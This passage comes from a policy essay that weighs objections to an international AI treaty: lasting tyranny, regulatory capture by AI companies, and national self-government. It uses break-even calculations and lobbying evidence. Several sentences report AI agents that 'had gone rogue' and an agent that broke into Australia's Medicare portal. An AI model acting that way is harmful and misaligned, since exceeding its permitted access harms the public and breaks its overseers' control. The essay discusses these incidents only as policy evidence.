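Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became lasting bans. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombining DNA soon after declaring it. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects a halt to AI to become a lasting ban if developers first have to prove that a system is safe, because nobody knows how to prove it. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

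These examples show that restrictions last, but not that they become oppressive. Germany closed its reactors and stayed a democracy, and a later parliament could have reversed the decision. A long ban can lead to tyranny only if somebody uses the powers behind it for another purpose.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes what he considers an example of this. The US Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought the department was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic, but he objected that it was trying to damage the company's other business with a power from a 2018 defence law meant to keep parts from the Chinese company Huawei out of American weapons. The department had also threatened to use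 the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to keep steel mills and munitions factories running during the Korean War.

Patel argues that if officials can do this with laws that have nothing to do with AI, a law written for AI would give them far more power. He is especially worried about terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk". A government could call a model deceptive because it criticises the government's tariffs. It could call a model a threat to national security because it refuses to help with surveillance, and treat any refusal of an order as a sign that the model is out of control.

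Patel has found a real weakness, but it affects some proposals more than others. Whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP does not depend on whether it criticised tariffs. The danger is greater where officials judge whether a model is acceptably safe, as they would under the conditional treaty. Patel's evidence also concerns one national government acting under national law. An international agreement might restrain such a government if it stated what regulators may not demand of a developer. It might also let officials excuse their actions by claiming that the agreement required them.

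Patel would instead ban particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against AI-powered surveillance by the state. These laws suit harms that courts can punish afterwards. They do much less about accidents such as the Medicare break-in, since hacking was already illegal, and prosecution would be impossible after human extinction. He concedes that some regulation may be inevitable and that coordination could reduce the risks, but he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a future government would not be tempted to abuse. He also says he changed his mind repeatedly while writing the essay.

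Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, doubts that governments have the right incentives, even if nobody means to abuse power. In the discussion of his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he gave the example of a farmer about to retire, who has a reason to look after the soil because ruined land would sell for less, whereas a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. He admitted that companies' incentives are also badly wrong in important ways. His example works best for damage that buyers can see and price. A company's share price can't reflect a disaster that kills all the shareholders, unless investors see the danger coming and the price falls beforehand.

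Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned with the prospects for regulation, answered that everyone knows regulation often misfires, but the world has to try it because it is in even more danger without it. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought this reasoning was dangerous. He argued that if you believe nearly everything is lost, your best hope is that you are wrong, and in that case drastic action could wreck a world that would have been fine. Ngo's argument is strongest against measures that nobody can undo. It applies much less to a duty to report large training runs, which a parliament could repeal, and Kokotajlo's own minimum proposal was a set of reporting duties.

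### No outside refuge or rival

Totalitarian states have so far been short-lived. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. In extracts from a draft of his chapter, posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan suggests that such regimes depend on finding successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn undermines their loyalty. A world government would have no freer countries to compete with, and no outside power could defeat it as the Allies defeated Germany.

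The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving abroad to escape bad policies. Emigration protects those who leave and puts some pressure on governments that want to keep their taxpayers.

An agreement on AI would remove much less than a world government would. About 200 countries would keep their own armies, courts and borders, and somebody fleeing censorship or high taxes could still find a country without them. Only people who wanted to train a forbidden model or do forbidden research would have nowhere to go. Supporters can fairly say that most critics of world government object to something no AI treaty proposes.

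The answer is less reassuring if national power comes to depend on AI. Suppose an agreement let two governments control nearly all advanced chips and authorised them to bomb unregistered data centres. Other countries would still exist but might be too weak to resist them. The two governments would remain rivals, which would offer some protection unless they found they could gain more by dividing the world between them.

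In the discussion on Econlib, one reader suggested that world government has an advantage Caplan had left out, because would-be dictators need a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers and a world government would have none. An AI regulator might not need a foreign enemy, since it could always claim, sometimes correctly, that someone was hiding chips.

### What AI adds

Surveillance used to require a great many people. In most countries, cameras record far more than anybody has time to watch. Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. His figures assume one image from each camera every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image and a price of 10 cents per million tokens:

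- One camera produces about 3.15 million images a year, or 3.15 billion tokens.
- Analysing them costs about $315.
- For 100 million cameras, the total is about $31.5 billion a year, which he rounds to $30 billion.

If the price continued to fall tenfold every year, as he expects, the same surveillance would cost about $300 million two years later. The estimate leaves out the cost of connecting the cameras and of acting on what the software finds.

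Enforcement has also depended on people, who can refuse orders. Patel recalls the East German border guards who did not fire on the crowds in 1989. An AI system that always obeys its owner would fire if ordered to, or at least would not refuse for the guards' reasons.

Death is another limit that AI could weaken. Dictators have so far had to hand over power to somebody, and successors often change course. *Stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a ruler might avoid this by putting an AI system in charge of the army and the police. The system would have instructions to pursue the same goals for ever, and error-correcting copies would stop those goals from drifting. That would remove one of the three forces that the organisation credits with ending past regimes. The other two are outside competition and internal resistance.

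This premise is the best supported of the four on surveillance, but there is much less evidence for the immortal AI dictator, which would need technology that nobody has. The premise also holds whether or not countries agree on common rules, because a government can already buy cheap camera analysis without a treaty. It therefore counts against a global regulator only to the extent that the regulator gives governments new powers or removes their rivals. A halt might even keep more advanced tools from a dictator, though the cheap ones would stay in use.

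80,000 Hours thinks that a lasting totalitarian regime is unlikely because a would-be dictator would have to win control of much of the world, overcome fierce resistance and solve hard technical problems. Using a simple calculation, it estimates the probability at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It takes Caplan's point about world government seriously but doesn't decide how to weigh the danger against the need for strong international institutions.

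### A break-even rule

One way to set out this trade-off is to treat extinction as a loss of 1 and lasting tyranny as a loss of v. Let r be the number of percentage points by which a regime lowers the probability of extinction, and t the number by which it raises the probability of lasting tyranny. If nothing else matters, the regime is worth having when

r > t × v

Suppose that a treaty adds 3 points to the risk of tyranny and that tyranny is half as bad as extinction. The treaty then has to lower the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 points. It passes if it achieves 4 points and fails if it achieves only 1. Other assumptions change the result:

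| Added risk of tyranny (t) | Badness of tyranny (v) | Extinction risk must fall by more than | If r = 4 | If r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.25 points | Passes | Passes |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 1.5 points | Passes | Fails |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 4.5 points | Fails | Fails |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 5 points | Fails | Fails |

Nobody has measured any of the three quantities. Human extinction has never happened, so r depends on opinions about how likely it is and how much a treaty would help. One opponent of a pause in the 2023 debate put the existential risk from technical failures of AI control at 1 to 2 per cent and the chance of tyranny under a successful global pause at 30 to 40 per cent. Since a treaty can't remove more risk than there is, a pause isn't justified on those numbers unless tyranny is less than about a fifteenth as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk of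 extinction at 10 per cent, thinks a treaty would halve it, and expects the treaty to add 3 percentage points to the risk of tyranny will accept it unless they think tyranny is much worse than extinction.

In the rule, t is only the risk of lasting totalitarianism that a particular treaty adds. Caplan's 5 per cent and the figure below 1 per cent from 80,000 Hours are unsuitable values for t because they estimate the total risk from every cause, and over very different periods. A treaty could even reduce the risk, making t negative, because AI without common rules may also breed tyranny.

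Nobody could measure the value of v. 80,000 Hours says that permanent totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, one reader preferred extinction to a stagnant totalitarian state and suspected that people who wanted strict controls had never lived in one. Wei Dai replied that he arguably had, and that he supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent totalitarianism. Duration also matters, because a regime that collapses after 80 years, though horrific for those who live under it, destroys far less of humanity's future than one that never ends. The variables t and v therefore have to refer to the same kind of regime.

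The rule also leaves out the harm a regime does by delaying AI, even when it works exactly as intended. Barnett pointed out in the same discussion that about 0.7 per cent of people die every year. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a year's delay would be about as bad for people alive today as 0.7 points of extinction risk. Adding this to the required 1.5 points gives 2.2 for a one-year halt and about 8.5 for a ten-year halt. A treaty with r = 4 would meet the threshold for a one-year halt but not for a ten-year halt. The assumption that AI would immediately end all death is extremely generous, and anyone who cares equally about future generations will give the delay much less weight. Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who care mostly about those now alive, a one-year pause would have to improve the odds by more than 0.7 points, but he expected a pause at the right moment to improve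 them by at least ten.

Even with invented numbers, the rule shows a mistake that is easy to make when a treaty contains several powers:

| Power | Fall in extinction risk | Added risk of tyranny | Required fall if v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | 2 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Limits on research | 1 point | 1.5 points | 0.75 points |
| Monitoring of home computers | 0.5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points |
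| All three | 3.5 points | 6.7 points | 3.35 points |

The complete package just passes, although monitoring home computers clearly fails on its own. Without the monitoring, the treaty would lower the risk of extinction by 3 points and would need to lower it by only 0.85 to pass. Negotiators should therefore test each power separately, unless one is useless without another. Supporters skip this step when they defend a whole treaty by pointing to the danger of extinction, as do critics who reject all of it because of the tag around everyone's neck.

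### Limits on what an authority may do

The risk of tyranny depends partly on the limits that governments write into the treaty. A narrow mandate would define what the regulator covers by numbers of chips and computing operations. It could also permanently ban the regulator from actions such as telling developers which political opinions a model may express or reading users' conversations. The conduct in Patel's tariff example would then be plainly illegal, so a developer would at least have grounds to sue.

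But a narrow mandate goes out of date. A ban on reading conversations, for example, would hinder inspectors if they later had to check whether people were using existing models to speed up AI research. Governments could let officials adjust numerical limits within a fixed range and require every parliament's approval for any new kind of monitoring. That approval might take years, which would protect liberty but leave a gap in the regime in the meantime.

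Inspections can also be designed to reveal little. The software Ansari describes recognises AI training with 95 per cent accuracy without anyone reading the data. Suppose a country has 10,000 registered clusters, 20 of them are training illegally, and the software is wrong about 5 per cent of both legal and illegal clusters. It would flag 19 of the 20 illegal clusters and 499 legal ones. If a flag were enough to justify a full search, 96 per cent of searches would expose an innocent operator's business. If inspectors needed further evidence first, some illegal runs would finish before they arrived.

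Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system that works only when several independent bodies give permission. This is a version of the separation of powers, and it has a measurable price. Imagine five bodies, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of somebody who wants to abuse the system. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a search that is urgently needed. If the bodies fail independently of each other, the results are:

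| Permission needed from | Chance that abuse is possible | Chance of blocking a necessary search |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| Three of the five | 0.9 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| All five | 0.001 per cent | 41 per cent |

A majority rule seems like a good compromise here, but it depends on the bodies being independent. If one powerful government appoints three of them, anyone who captures that government can control the majority. An international regulator could spread the appointments among rival states, which a national regulator can't do, but rival states would be more likely to block each other's searches.

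Courts would protect individuals, whom the other limits help only indirectly. A researcher could argue that her work falls outside the ban, or a company could argue that inspectors misread its records. The main difficulty is speed, because an illegal training run can be over in days and few courts decide anything that fast. The regulator would therefore need the power to stop a run first and defend the order in court afterwards. Governments could make such an order lapse after, say, 30 days unless a judge confirmed it, and require compensation if the judge did not. Judges would need to see secret evidence about chips and training methods, and all governments, including those that provide most of the enforcement, would have to obey the judges' rulings.

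### Exit and expiry

A right to leave and an end date would do the most to keep a mistake from becoming permanent, but they are also the hardest limits to reconcile with an agreement that works.

An agreement that expired after five years unless its members renewed it would reverse the default that worries Barnett. Supporters of a ban would have to win the argument again, rather than rely on the lack of proof that AI is safe. But a government that expected the agreement to end would have a reason to prepare for a race. In the fourth year, it could assemble a team, design a model and get its registered clusters ready. With a large enough site, whoever was best prepared could have a new model two weeks after the agreement ended. Rivals would know this and prepare too, and each side could then cite the other's preparations as a reason not to renew.

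The voting rule matters as much as the date. If an agreement with 30 members needs 20 votes for renewal, 11 members can end it. If it continues unless 20 members vote to stop, 11 can keep it in force. The second rule makes the agreement more stable, but a large country that controlled the supply of chips would need to pressure only ten smaller ones to preserve an agreement most members wanted to end.

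Governments could reduce the conflict by giving different powers different end dates. The register of chips could be permanent, while the right to search buildings and the limits on research would lapse every few years unless renewed. If a renewal vote failed, countries could still see whether a rival was starting a large training run. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, though, knowing that a race is close can make it more dangerous when there is no restraint. Keeping the register might still be safer than suddenly losing both the restraint and the monitoring.

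A right to withdraw raises the same problem for a single country. If Meridia could keep its chips running after giving 12 months' notice, the notice would be useless, because it could train its model in the first two weeks. Its chips would have to stay locked until the notice period ended, to give other countries time to respond. Under the stricter MIRI agreement, a departing country permanently loses its large clusters and still faces the threat of force under Article XII. A country that dislikes how the two leading powers run the agreement can leave, but it gains very little by leaving on these terms.

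The right to withdraw also belongs to governments, and an oppressive treaty regime may suit the government of the country where it does the most harm. A researcher who lives there can't withdraw from the treaty herself, so her protection would have to come from a court that her government obeys.

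## The objection that AI companies would capture the rules

Even if a treaty limits what officials may do to AI companies, the companies may still have a large say in what the officials decide. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or another narrow group, instead of the public. People can compare a captured national regulator's rules with those of other countries, but a captured global regulator would apply the same bad rules everywhere. Critics also find it suspicious that OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for international coordination.

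### How an industry gains control of its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate the idea with him.

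Stigler attributes capture to the fact that a few companies gain a lot while many people each lose a little. The Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* gives the example of a rule that takes $5 from each of a million customers and gives it to one company, which could spend $1 million on lobbyists and still come out $4 million ahead. A customer who took an afternoon off work to object would lose more than $5 in wages. ProMarket (2021) explains that a small group of producers can also organise more easily than a million strangers, and can reward helpful officials with jobs later. Another ProMarket essay argues that Stigler claimed too much, because his theory doesn't explain why companies often spend heavily to defeat regulation.

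The economist Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that self-interested companies often have sincere allies. His article's title, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, refers to American bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because they shut their legal competitors for a day, as the Cato Institute recounts. In AI, the Baptists would be researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that wants fewer rivals. According to the R Street Institute, sincere campaigners can persuade lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, and industry experts can then shape the resulting rules to suit themselves.

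Such alliances also form around treaties. Wikipedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists* describes an argument by Yandle and Buck that environmental groups provided the moral support for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, while some companies and countries used it to seek an advantage over their rivals. But such an alliance doesn't show that the rule is bad, since a ban on Sunday alcohol sales could reduce drunkenness even if it also enriched bootleggers.

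AI regulators are especially exposed to capture because they depend on companies for expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes this to the speed of innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies and the gap in knowledge between those companies and regulators. An official who wants to understand why a model failed a test may have to ask its developer, who can answer honestly and still choose which problems to mention.

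People who move between government and AI developers create a further risk. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. A developer's former employee may bring its assumptions into government without intending to favour it.

### One regulator or many

A company that wants to influence 30 national regulators needs lobbyists in 30 capitals, and a single regulator that resists can expose what the others have overlooked. Lobbying one international body costs less. The public also watches such a body less closely, since few voters could name their country's delegate to a standards committee.

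Committees like these would probably settle many of the details, and attending them costs money. Suppose sending one expert to every meeting costs $150,000 a year in salary and travel. A large developer can easily spend $900,000 to send six, but a consumer group with an annual budget of $1 million can't. The developer's experts may then write most of the text because they are there, much as critics say happened with shipping rules at the International Maritime Organization and with bank rules in the Basel process.

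An international body also has a protection that a national agency lacks, because many governments have to agree. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose 30 governments are members, and each has a 5 per cent chance, independently of the others, of voting as a company wishes:

- If every decision needs unanimity, the company has a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one government to block a rule it dislikes.
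- If 20 votes are enough, it needs 11 governments to block the rule, and its chance of finding them is about one in ten million.

Under either voting rule, a company has almost no chance of getting its own measure adopted with captured votes alone. These chances are only illustrative, because a company can use the same arguments and trade association everywhere, so capturing one government isn't independent of capturing another. But they show that unanimity protects against rules written to suit a company while making it easy for one to block rules altogether.

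### Compliance costs and small developers

Stigler's theory is often used to warn that large companies will welcome strict rules because small competitors can't afford them. Many costs of compliance, such as legal advice and a documentation system, are much the same for a small company as for a large one. This table assumes a fixed cost of $5 million a year and a profit of 10 per cent of revenue:

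| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| $500 million | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| $50 billion | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

The smallest company loses half its profit, while the largest loses a tiny share. The largest may even gain. It pays $5 million, but it keeps more than that in profit if the rule shuts out a competitor that would have taken more than $50 million, or 0.1 per cent, of its sales.

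Compliance is a minor obstacle at the frontier, though. Another $5 million in compliance costs will not deter a developer that has to spend $1 billion on a training run. The entry barrier matters more for companies that train smaller models or adapt somebody else's.

Lawmakers can exempt those companies. Illinois did so in 2026 with SB 315, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Counting affiliates stops a large company from escaping the rules by putting its models into a small subsidiary. California and New York use the same revenue threshold. An international agreement could copy it, and the $100 million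 company in the table would then pay little or nothing.

A revenue threshold answers most of the complaint about small competitors, but it leaves other problems:

- Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model and have only the lighter duties.
- A company with revenue of $499 million has a reason to delay growth, or to sell itself to a larger company that already pays for compliance.
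- The threshold itself becomes something to lobby over, because moving it can exempt a particular company.

The number of companies affected will probably also grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the operations count includes computation used for material changes to an earlier model. A small company that modifies a very large open model might therefore become a frontier developer, depending on how officials read this provision.

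Fixed penalties favour large companies, as fixed costs do. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is 0.006 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion.

### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. They held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, and ten with people from civil society organisations, four of them European. They invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interview lasted between 40 and 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels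 of influence and asked which mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists meet officials, often privately or at social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
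| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to executives and engineers with high prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what journalists report | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. A majority worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, though the leading developers now have. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

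The counts show which channels the experts recognised but don't measure how much policy changed as a result. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they warn that their findings may not apply to international institutions. Even so, the interviews weaken the simplest version of the objection, that large companies want strict global rules to crush small ones, because the experts were more worried about companies that want to avoid rules.

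Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of capture. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to threats against whistleblowers, and counted 249 instances. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, so the results depend on which articles are chosen. Two people read each article. They initially agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion.

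Birhane and colleagues also define capture very broadly. Two of the most frequent mechanisms they identify are ignoring existing laws and misinterpreting them, but a company can break a law without having any influence on the regulator. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their paper is more useful as a list of tactics to watch for.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one possible channel of company influence more directly. American agencies often invite written comments on proposed rules, and companies might gain influence by submitting large amounts of technical evidence. They analysed 2,664 comments from 40 such consultations on AI. For comments of the same length, companies supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more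 research and law. Public comments alone therefore don't seem to give companies control of the evidence. But the study covers only the publicly visible part of lobbying, and a company that has already made its case privately has less need to cite sources in a public comment.

### Lobbying on the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing test of what companies would do if many countries negotiated a shared law. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold. Another said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings senior members of the European Commission held about AI in 2023 were with industry.

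The best-known individual case is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who later advised the French developer Mistral and owned shares in it. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some duties. Protecting smaller developers is a reasonable aim, but this case shows that exemptions for them can also result from lobbying.

The final law still imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, so companies did not get everything they wanted. The dispute then moved to the code of practice, which explains in more detail how providers can meet these duties. Companies took part in drafting the code, and according to Birhane and colleagues, each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

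A similar problem arises with technical standards, which cover subjects such as the accuracy and testing of high-risk systems. Expert committees at the European standards organisations write them. Once the Commission has recognised a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. A committee can therefore decide how much testing a recruitment program needs without a vote by elected politicians. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that industry has the money and staff to dominate such committees. Birhane and colleagues also cite investigations that found technology companies had an outsized influence on the standards. These investigations come largely from campaign groups, so they are better evidence of who took part than of what the standards would have required otherwise.

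A global body would probably need both codes and standards, because a treaty can't specify every test. Even if companies failed to weaken the treaty itself, they could still make it much less effective when the codes and standards are written, since fewer people are watching at that stage.

### What companies have supported and opposed in the United States

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring safety evaluations of large AI models and a way to shut them down. OpenAI opposed it and argued for federal action instead. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the company had not criticised any specific provision, according to Longterm Wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it regulated models by their size without adequately considering whether people would use them in high-risk settings.

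Two years later OpenAI supported two California laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. The industry was divided over them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because California would have its own system while national and international standards were still developing. Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026, the same day OpenAI called for mandatory national rules.

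These laws require much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Audits are voluntary, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. OpenAI had a more obvious interest in SB 3444, an Illinois bill it supported in April 2026. It would give developers some protection from lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as long as they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)).

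| Proposal | OpenAI's position | What it meant for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Against | Compulsory safety evaluations and a shutdown capability |
| SB 3444 (April 2026) | For | Protection from some lawsuits |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (September 2026) | For | Voluntary audits that could reduce liability |
| Mandatory national rules (September 2026) | For | Testing before release and independent assessment, also for competitors |

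The proposal in the last row is the hardest to explain by self-interest alone, because tests before release could delay OpenAI's own products. Reuters connected the proposal with incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, so the company may have become more worried. It may also have expected rules after those incidents and preferred to help write them. In August OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law, and an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe was only part of its motive.

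Parts of the industry have also worked against binding rules. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* notes that top executives of AI companies met President Trump at the end of September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pledged tens of millions of dollars in 2025 to political groups promoting "industry-friendly policies". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It adds that a central regulator could be influenced by other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies. Those groups might want rules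 that are too strict, so a regulator could be captured even if it resisted every AI company.

Companies have a more ordinary reason to want harmonised rules. A developer with customers in 50 countries saves money if it has to prepare only one safety report. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged California to bring its rules into line with emerging global standards, and suggested that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice. This would be a form of mutual recognition, but signing a code doesn't prove that a company follows it. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) later described the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. If such a framework is built on those laws, a company that shapes a state law may also be shaping an international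 rule.

### How to tell capture from agreement

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A good rule that a company lobbied for is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad rule that a government adopted without any company's help. The public interest is hard to define, since the experts in the 17 interviews named 14 different goals for regulating AI.

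A company's support for a rule therefore proves little by itself, but it is more informative when the rule would cost the company money. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested. If the company supports a rule that would increase its profits, the observer learns nothing, because either kind of company would do that. But if 60 per cent of sincere companies and 10 per cent of self-interested ones would support a rule that reduced their profits, the company's support for that rule raises the probability that it is sincere from 50 to 86 per cent.

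Companies' private behaviour is more revealing than their public statements. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive when they talk to officials. A company's support is more credible if it would still back the proposal without the part that benefits it. OpenAI, for example, could show that it cares about the safety reports in SB 3444 by supporting a bill that required them but gave no protection from lawsuits. Support is also less suspicious if independent researchers with nothing to gain asked for the same rule first.

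By these standards, SB 813 and AB 1405 are weak evidence of capture. Part of the industry opposed them, and legislators had their own reason for wanting outside auditors. As Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan put it, a company should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 3444 is more suspicious because the company gains protection and people harmed by AI could lose a claim to compensation. The companies' calls for an international body are harder to judge because the companies have not yet had to accept a specific limit on their own work.

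### Remedies

A regulator with its own experts depends less on what companies tell it. Wei and colleagues recommend more money for technical staff in government and civil society, and independent funding for research. An international body could employ 200 specialists at $500,000 each for $100 million a year. If the companies it oversaw had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1 per cent would cover this. The treaty should fix the rate so that a company can't put pressure on the regulator by reducing its contribution after a critical report.

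Independent evaluators help only if they can afford to report bad news. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would switch to another firm after a critical report. That report would cost the auditor $10 million over five years. If outsiders discover only one in ten concealed faults, the penalty for concealing one has to exceed $100 million before reporting it is more profitable. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing the auditor itself and not letting the developer dismiss it. Illinois requires large developers to hire their own auditors, which leaves much of the incentive to conceal faults in place. California forbids auditors to check their own earlier work or to have interests that would impair their objectivity.

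A cheaper measure is a public register of every meeting between a company and an official, along with the documents they exchanged. The 77 per cent figure for the Commission exists only because its members register their meetings. But most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. It doesn't reveal which questions officials never thought to ask, and the experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel of influence. Inviting consumer groups and independent researchers before drafting begins would do more to address that, though it would slow negotiations.

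Limits on job moves are harder to set. California bars auditing firms from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for the matter being audited at that company within the past 12 months. An international body could apply a similar rule to its inspectors and also stop them from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave. A long ban protects their independence but discourages the few people who understand frontier models from applying. Higher salaries would make the ban easier to accept.

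Governments should put these safeguards into the founding agreement. Birhane and colleagues warn that safeguards become hard to introduce once capture is well advanced, and under a unanimity rule a single government friendly to the companies could block them. But even strict rules for an international body's staff would not apply to the ministers and officials who instruct its members. A company that can't influence the inspectors can still lobby its own government, and that may be enough if the government has a veto.

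## The objections from national self-government and unequal power among states

Some governments would reject an international AI regulator even if no company could influence it. The United States wants each country to make its own AI law. Many poorer countries worry that a few powerful states would write common rules that everyone else would have to follow. Some scholars of international institutions also doubt that one regime is safer than several, because a single regime's mistakes would apply everywhere.

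### The American case for national law

Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that his government would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as MeriTalk reports. His reason was that Americans' elected representatives would make the law for Americans, and he said other governments should do the same for their own people.

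Voters can remove a legislator who passes a bad AI law, and the next legislature can repeal it. If 30 governments have written a rule together, voters in one country can't change it alone, because their new government has to persuade the other 29 or leave the agreement. A shared minimum reduces this loss of control, since each country can still adopt stricter rules, but a country can't adopt rules looser than the minimum while it stays in the agreement.

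This argument is about who should make AI law, and it doesn't show that anyone will. Kratsios pointed to the government's work with developers on testing new models, to clearinghouses that coordinate fixes for security holes, and to existing law enforcement powers. Days later, President Trump presented a voluntary accord with technology companies at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models internally, have a team verify the monitoring, hire outside auditors and put independent board members in charge of oversight, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump called the promises "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce them. No legislature voted on the accord, so Kratsios's appeal to elected representatives does little to support it.

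The administration also applies the argument selectively. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, note that Trump has tried to stop American states from regulating AI, although their legislators are elected too. One defence is that a developer in California sells in all 50 states and can harm people in all of them, but supporters of international rules make the same argument about countries. The Australian parliament's power to make law for Australians did little to protect the Medicare portal from an agent running inside an American company.

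### Treaties that only some countries keep

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object to binding limits on American AI for a different reason. They welcome dialogue between governments, but they think a treaty would hold back only the countries that keep their word:

1. States break their legal commitments when they feel that their security or prosperity is in danger.
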